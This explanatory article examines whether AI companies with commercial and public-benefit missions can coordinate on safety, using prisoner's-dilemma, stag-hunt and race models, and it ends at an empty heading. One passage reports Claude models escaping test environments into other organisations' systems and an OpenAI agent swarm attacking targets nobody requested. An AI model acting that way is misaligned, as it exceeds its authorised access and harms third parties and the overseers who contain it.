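# Can AI companies with both commercial and research missions coordinate to avoid catastrophe?

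## What is a mixed-mission AI company, and what would coordination ask of it?

A mixed-mission company is an organisation that must earn money for its investors and also claims a research or public-benefit purpose. Many frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, fit that description. They sell chatbots and coding tools and publish research, and some warn that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. They also compete for the same customers, investors and staff. Preventing a catastrophe might require them to coordinate, which means acting on a shared understanding about safety while still competing in other respects.

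OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to its models. Its page *Our structure* gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic sells the Claude models, and its page *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models, which Google sells through its cloud service and uses in its search engine. It describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

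These purposes differ in legal standing. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, while Alphabet is a conventional corporation. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies use to register shares for public sale. In it, the company told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

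Anthropic's founders deliberately combined the two missions because they believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company should influence its rivals by publishing safety methods they can adopt and by attracting recruits with responsible practices they then have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He is an interested party describing the benefits of his own company's strategy, but he also concedes a point his critics would make, that a company at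 the front speeds up the whole field.

### Why catastrophe changes the incentives

An AI catastrophe would hurt both the company that caused it and its competitors, whereas an ordinary product failure may send customers to those competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms whose profits both end permanently when disaster strikes, however careful either of them was. In that case, even a firm with no public purpose has a selfish reason to avoid disaster.

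That reason is weaker than it looks, because the company would bear only a small part of the total loss. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $5 billion by skipping a round of testing and releasing early. Doing so raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, and the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, including the company's own value. The company's expected loss is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which leaves it with an expected net gain of $4 billion. Everyone else's expected loss is $99 billion. Economists call that $99 billion an externality, a cost of one company's action that falls on others and is missing from its own accounts.

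Even a fairly weak public mission could close the gap. If the company gave other people's losses a twentieth of the weight it gave its own, it would count another $4.95 billion against the early release and would run the tests. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slow down more readily when they take some account of social losses. But in any real case the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and a company that wants to release early can guess low.

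Other industries have ways of making companies bear such costs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that drug makers, who also gain by reaching the market first, do not compete by cutting back on safety because regulation, liability law and wary customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and a court cannot collect more than a company owns, which matters most for the largest disasters. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and the company publicised their argument that competition could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety.

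Experts outside the companies see a similar mismatch between those who create the danger and those who bear it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 specialists rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which participants could read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsibility for acting. It also ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks, and estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. That estimate is far from negligible, but it summarises opinion, and the study defined "catastrophic" as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than a permanent loss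 of human control.

Safety work has the reverse problem, in that its benefits also reach rivals who did not pay for it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of security. Every company is safer when its competitors protect their systems well, but each would rather its competitors bore the expense. This free-riding, or benefiting from others' precautions without sharing the expense, can leave the whole industry spending less on safety than its members would like.

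### Three levels of coordination

Sharing safety information is the least demanding form of coordination. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that publishes such incidents faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while its rivals learn what to look for. After an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei urged every frontier developer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to behave as if it had happened to them.

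Common standards require more of a company, because they commit it to work it might otherwise skip. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord with four layers of checking. It says a company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the rest. The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such standards are commercially tolerable because every signatory pays for roughly the same audits, so their competitive positions stay about the same. However, a company can gain a slight advantage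 by signing and then skimping on the checks.

Joint restraint on development or release is the most demanding level of coordination, since companies would have to give up revenue and possibly a lead. Amodei's September essay proposed it as "pacing", or developing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed on its own to only one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei wrote that limiting the speed of progress needed coordination across the industry, and that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

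Two months later Anthropic did slow down alone, delaying pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. In the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No rival had committed to match the delay, so it was not coordination.

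### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why some coordination is easy and some is hard. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide once whether to show restraint or race, without seeing the other's decision. Restraint means keeping safety work at an acceptable level and accepting the delay, while racing means dropping that work to go faster. The payoffs cover everything a company cares about, including both profit and mission. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

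In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while its rival holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing, so A races. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A races again. Restraint is never the best reply, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other company does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. More trust does not help, because the surer A is that B will hold back, the more A expects to gain by racing.

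The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, changes two of the payoffs. Each company gets 5 if both hold back, and a company that races alone gets only 3.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now gets 5 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it prefers to restrain. If B races, A still prefers to race, by 1 to 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 5*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so A does better by restraining whenever *p* is above one third. A promise, an inspection or a record of good behaviour can lead A to restrain, because A only needs enough confidence that B will too.

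Askell and colleagues generalise this comparison and find five things that favour cooperation: trust, a larger reward for joint restraint, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone, a smaller gain for one that races alone, and a worse result when everyone races. All five can change. If customers in the prisoner's dilemma left a visibly careless company, cutting the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2.5, the game would become an assurance game. A would still need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back for restraint to be its better choice.

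Fear of a shared catastrophe can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that in the original dilemma, racing by either company or both exposes each of them to an expected loss of 2.5. The lone racer's payoff then drops from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the expected loss were only 1.5, the lone racer would still get 3.5, and the dilemma would remain. Which game the companies are playing therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe racing is and how much of the harm they count as their own.

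Both companies have to give the loss enough weight, however. If A values the loss at 2.5 and B values it at 1.5, B races whatever A does, and A races too because it knows this. In this example, a sincere mission at one company achieves nothing unless its rival shares that mission or something else holds the rival back. But if a second racer makes the disaster more likely, A would hold back even when B races, provided that A's own racing added more than 1 to its expected loss.

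In some races, companies have less to gain from coordination than the prisoner's dilemma implies. In one round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players get 2 each and two careful players get 1 each. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful can expect 59 each. Two who are always reckless can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, which falls as risk builds up over the rounds. Being careful is better for both only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. Below that, the players have no common interest in slowing down, even if the public would benefit.

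These tables simplify the situations real companies face. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can exercise restraint to different degrees, that a company may misread whether its rival is keeping an agreement, and that the advantage of being first, which the whole problem depends on, is sometimes small or absent. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than it is in a single decision.

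Different levels of coordination may involve different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios that applies game theory to AI safety, models races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, companies will find it easier to share information and adopt standards than to agree to slow down.

Public statements do little to show whether these companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making most pacing conditional on what the rest of the industry does. A company in an assurance game would take that position, since it wants to restrain itself if others will. So would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which gains from its rivals' restraint and can race once they have slowed. Anthropic's six-week delay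 is better evidence because the company gave something up, but it does not show what the company would do if a rival were pulling ahead. If these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, can their missions, or the institutions around them, move them to an assurance game?

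## Why do companies that fear a catastrophe still race?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company can only restrain or race. Real companies also decide how much safety to give up, which depends on how far ahead they are and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small model of this decision. Every team in the model understands the danger and weighs it correctly, yet the race can still end in disaster more than half the time.

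### How rivals wear down each other's safety

Each team in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could build a powerful AI without precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working as intended and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team.

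A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up can overtake it by cutting precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ to win, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has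 no reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent.

The leader in the first case accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster because, if it insisted on more safety, the runner-up would win with a safety level of about 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. Anthropic's founders argue similarly that a safety-minded company should stay at the front. The model partly supports their argument, since a win by the leader is safer than a win by the runner-up, but competition from the runner-up limits how much safety the leader can choose and still win.

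In this model, a public mission affects the race by raising or lowering a company's enmity. A company that wants AI to go well for humanity has low enmity if it trusts its rivals to achieve that, but high enmity if it thinks they would misuse a powerful AI, however unselfish its motives. If two companies each trusted only itself with powerful AI, their race would be very dangerous.

Sharing the winnings could lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the companies value those donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves their effective enmity, which lowers the chance of disaster in the example above from 60 percent to 20 percent. But if they place no value on the donations, the pledge has no effect, because it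 shrinks the rewards of winning and losing in the same proportion. The clause therefore works only if the companies' missions are at least partly sincere.

Adding more teams usually raises the danger, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

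Knowledge of capabilities can also be harmful. If neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. In a later model, from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, such knowledge can also help, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. But rivals who discover that they are close may start cutting corners. Companies that share safety information should therefore consider how much it reveals about their progress.

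The model leaves out a lot by assuming a single race with one winner, in which cutting precautions always increases speed at the same rate. In an ordinary market, a company that finishes a month behind the leader may keep most of its customers, so its enmity should be fairly low. Enmity is high only if a company believes that the first powerful AI will decide nearly everything.

### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

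A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can never do worse than zero, so it always has something to gain from taking part. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, even when each would expect to lose by building it.

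In the model, each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed, so each company's budget shrinks as the number of companies grows. Each company also puts a larger share of its budget into speed. One explanation is that a company's precautions matter most if it gets there first, which is less likely when there are more competitors. Beyond a certain number of companies, they still race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

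An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI carries a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, including those that didn't take part. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 30. Even a company certain to win would expect to lose 35, because it is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 100. Now suppose two companies are racing and a third is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it expects to lose 50. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose 45. So it joins, and all three expect to lose 45, although they would lose nothing if none of them raced.

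Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would also hit companies outside the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This helps explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. The pressure to keep up also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every company would relieve it. Their calls for industry-wide rules are therefore weak evidence that they are sincere about their mission.

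Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe would not deter companies from racing. In Tan's model of two competitors, the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. Each competitor suffers the same loss whether it or its rival causes the catastrophe, so that loss does not affect its choice between deploying and waiting. The same is true in the three-company example. If a company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, it would expect to lose 500 by staying out and 495 by joining, so joining would still be better by 5. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take all.

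This result and the earlier finding that fear of a shared catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game rest on different assumptions about what each company expects its rival to do. Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will keep going. Before a race begins, the size of the catastrophe matters a lot. In the three-company example, no company would want to start racing alone, because its expected loss would be 35 instead of 0, and a worse catastrophe would make starting even less attractive. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before the race, restraint can be stable if the catastrophe is severe enough.

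The cancellation also requires a company's own racing to add nothing to the danger. If the third company raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 56 percent by joining, it would expect to lose about 52 by joining and 50 by staying out, so it would stay out. When the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, an increase of only half a percentage point is enough to keep it out. A company that thinks its own work adds to the risk may therefore have a strong selfish reason to hold back. It has no such reason if it believes the catastrophe is coming whatever it does, and companies that are racing have an obvious motive to believe that.

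### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three companies that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. The companies go faster than they would if they set their pace together, both because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its own speed creates for the others (the hazard externality).

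The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the company chooses how much goes to capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each level, which carries its own risk.

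Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. The model then calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard for a company to accept it.

If a common rule slowed all three companies together, a month's delay would only postpone their profits, a loss Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. They would accept any month's delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.0025 in Gan's units.

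A company that slows down alone loses as much from waiting as it would in a joint slowdown, but it removes only a third as much of the hazard. The delay therefore has to be three times as valuable to be worthwhile, which raises the threshold to 0.75 percent.

A company that delays also falls behind its rivals. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start raises a company's chance of winning the prize from one in three to 55 percent. Fear of giving rivals such a lead adds 7.5 percentage points to the threshold, bringing it to about 8.3 percent. A month's delay would remove more hazard when companies are moving faster, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

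The table shows what Gan finds when both pressures are present, when only one is, and when a common rule removes both.

| Pressures on the companies | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
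| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and lower the 75 percent chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from removing the contest, rather than the hazard externality, depends on the order of removal. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65 percent.

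The order matters because the two pressures multiply. The contest adds 2.5 points to the threshold for slowing down when a company counts all the hazard from its own research. If the company counts only a third of that hazard, its threshold is three times as high, so the same contest adds 7.5 points.

The "contest only" row in Gan's model is the closest to a sincere mission. The companies still compete for the prize, but each one counts the harm its research might do to the other two as if it were its own. If all three did so, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent without any agreement between them. A company that also counted the public's losses, which Gan leaves out, would slow down further. But a 33 percent chance is still terrible, and one company with a mission would reduce the risk much less than three would.

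#### What Gan had to assume

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. In the same example, the group judged that strict government limits on risk would cut the 75 percent to 40, and this estimate determines how quickly safety research reduces risk in the model. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months and that the prize is half of the total value at stake.

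Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the contest strength that produced this result. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent threshold, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest actually is.

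The common rule is also less realistic than it first appears. A company that used only 0.06 percent of its compute for capability research would still make progress, because 69 months of doubling would multiply its compute nearly 3,000 times, and 0.06 percent of that is more than all the compute it had at the start. If compute grew more slowly, so would progress under the rule. It is easier to imagine companies accepting a rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, but that rule would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

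The answer also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. Removing the contest would account for 69 percent of that reduction if it came before removing the hazard externality, and 20 percent if it came after. The average is 44 percent, so the externality would matter slightly more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality would be enough to make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even with no prize for being first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed. A company that accepts such figures could race hard without an especially strong desire for the prize.

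#### Publishing research and auditing safety

In theory, companies with a research mission could slow the race by publishing. If every company in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, so the race would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all three companies together, and the company would have to account for all the hazard its research added. The companies would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

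In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, equally capable teams drop all their precautions because none has a lead. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still win by cutting safety, whereas no action lets Gan's companies win. Real publication falls between these cases because companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, so being first is still an advantage. Foreign competitors can also read what they publish. Partial openness might therefore make companies more equal without removing the reward for being first.

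Gan also applies the model to the White House accord on safety audits, which sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, racing companies would respond by putting all of their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share of compute for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would go faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

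Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the accord does not change the companies' speed. The model does not show how well the audits would work, but a fall of 21 percentage points would still be very valuable if they could achieve it.

### Does one company's restraint slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that one company can slow the race by moving first. If it can credibly commit to spending more on safety and going more slowly, its rivals will slow down too, and every company may end up better off. But a rival that suspects a trick will keep racing.

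Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three companies alone slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Investors would be unlikely to tolerate the slower pace for long, because Gan's formulas imply that the company would finish about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent.

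In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals have a reason to slow down and a reason to speed up. They are now more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But a little extra speed also improves their chances more than it would have before. Which reason is stronger depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps if it loses. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a losing company keeps, and with four, only if it is more than eight times.

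In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times what a losing company keeps, so when one company holds back slightly, the others do not respond. On those numbers, Anthropic's six-week delay would not be expected to slow anyone. If a company holds back much more, the others do slow down, because their chances of winning improve so much that they become more careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable. That resembles a large prize in Gan's model, where rivals would slow down too, so the two papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rival that slows down also moves the freed resources into safety. Gan's model holds safety spending fixed, so the spare compute goes to customers, and a slower rival is safer only because it has more time to learn. Whether restraint spreads in practice therefore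 depends partly on whether companies that slow down do more safety work.

Both papers find that more companies make the race riskier. In Gan's baseline, going from three companies to two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, a slightly larger reduction than near-total restraint by one company would achieve. Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each additional company added its own hazard instead, companies might slow down in response, but the overall risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

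Neither result establishes what would happen among companies that can watch and respond to each other over many years. In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace for the whole takeoff period and cannot punish a rival that speeds up later.

### Where markets do reward safety

Competition sometimes makes companies more cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company may delay a release so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for its own. Companies then deploy less than would be best for the industry. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more similar.

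Businesses that buy AI can also compete by making it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking can damage an agency's reputation. An agency that pays for extra safety training has fewer accidents and lower costs, and can take business from the others.

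The agencies as a group gain little when customers move from one to another, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. Competing for rivals' business also drives Gan's companies to go faster, but in Tsoy's model it leads to safer products because an agency gains its advantage by having fewer accidents. However, very strong competition can also shrink profits until the agencies have less reason to invest in anything.

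The developer has a weaker incentive than the agencies to make the model safer. A safer model is worth more to all of them, and the developer can charge more for it, but bargaining over the price leaves the developer with only part of the extra value. It may therefore spend less on safety than the industry would like. In Tsoy's economic model, shifting some of the agencies' existing legal liability to the developer does not change this, because the developer raises its fees. Adding new liability helps if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost reduces everyone's profits and may also reduce safety spending.

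Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. This matters because customers have much more reason to pay for reliability than for a lower chance of catastrophe. Suppose a travel agency worth $2 million handles 10,000 enquiries a month, and its chatbot gets 1 percent of them wrong at a cost of $50 each. A model that halved the errors would save the agency $2,500 a month. If a developer lowered the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, that would be worth $1 billion to the world but only $20 to the agency, even if the catastrophe would wipe the agency out. And the agency would get the $20 benefit whether it bought that developer's model or a competitor's.

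Reliability is also much easier to check than catastrophic risk. The agency can count its chatbot's mistakes after a few weeks and switch suppliers if there are too many, but it cannot observe a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened. Even a customer who cares deeply about catastrophe would have to rely on the developer's word or an auditor's, and a developer that had reduced the risk would struggle to prove it.

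Some safety work does serve both purposes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. A model that reliably follows its user's instructions is more useful, and it may also be easier to control. But the paper also argues that frontier developers are neglecting research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests are hard to sell to customers because they can delay a product by a few weeks without improving it, or prevent its release if they find a problem.

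## When would rival companies hold back without being forced to?

AI companies compete with each new model, so a company that cuts corners this year has to deal with its rivals' response next year. Expecting that response can keep companies careful even if they care only about their own profits. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a company doesn't have this reason to hold back, because it never faces its rival again.

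### Restraint in a repeated race

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 5, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose the same two companies repeat this game every period, with no fixed end. Each follows a rule called a grim trigger, which means it holds back until the other company races, then races forever.

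Whether the rule works depends on how much the companies value the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. A company that always holds back gets 3 every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

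which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Cheating gains the company 2 now and costs it 2 in every later period, so it needs to give the future only moderate weight.

Slow detection makes restraint harder. If the rival takes one extra period to notice, the cheating company gets 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. With three extra periods, δ must be at least 0.84.

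Punishing forever is risky, because one misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can stop an error from starting a spiral of distrust. In this game, forgiveness raises the minimum δ only a little, from 0.5 to 0.62 if the companies race for two periods after a violation and then hold back again.

A decisive final prize weakens the case for cooperation, because δ also includes the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose a company discounts next period's payoff by only 5 percent, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will have won the race for good by then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is low enough that it cheats. A larger prize also raises the δ needed for cooperation, to at least 0.96 if the payoff from racing alone is 50 instead of 5. And a company that won outright might never be punished, since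 its rivals could no longer compete with it.

Restraint is even harder to sustain if both companies know when their competition will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so both companies race. Since they will race then anyway, they have nothing to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would favour cooperation, but they add that very rapid progress could make it resemble a one-off game. Executives who think the first company to reach AGI will win everything therefore have less reason to cooperate than those who expect decades of competition, even if both fear a catastrophe equally.

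### Five conditions for cooperation

The five conditions that Askell and colleagues identify all come from one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that company A gives to B holding back. A does better by holding back when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The table explains the letters and gives an example of what might improve each term.

| Condition | Term | What might help |
|---|---|---|
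| High trust | *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, is high | A record of keeping promises |
| Shared upside | *a*, A's payoff if both hold back, is high | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b*, A's payoff from holding back alone, is not too low | Customers who wait for a careful company's later release |
| Low advantage | *c*, A's payoff from racing alone, is low | Fines and lawsuits against careless companies |
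| Shared downside | *d*, A's payoff if both race, is low | A common understanding of how dangerous a race would be |

Repetition improves several of these terms, and Askell and colleagues note that it can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. The next table shows the total payoffs over the repeated game when δ is 0.75 and each company chooses between the grim trigger and racing from the start.

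| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | B uses the grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the grim trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| A always races | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Company A does better with the grim trigger if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that company B is using it too. If A is wrong about B, it loses only a little, getting 3 instead of 4, because it stops holding back after one period. Companies that can withdraw quickly can therefore try cooperating with rivals they barely trust without risking much.

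The conditions also affect each other. When one company shows more trust in another, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust can spread the same way. Two companies that are nearly level have more to gain by cheating, and each knows this about the other, so trust is harder to keep. If one company thinks the risk is small, it sees little danger in racing, so a more cautious rival expects it to race and becomes less willing to hold back.

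Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI first instead of competing with it. If rivals believed such a promise, they would have less reason to cut corners near the end of a race, when the prospect of future dealings does the least to keep them cooperating.

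### Keeping pace with safety

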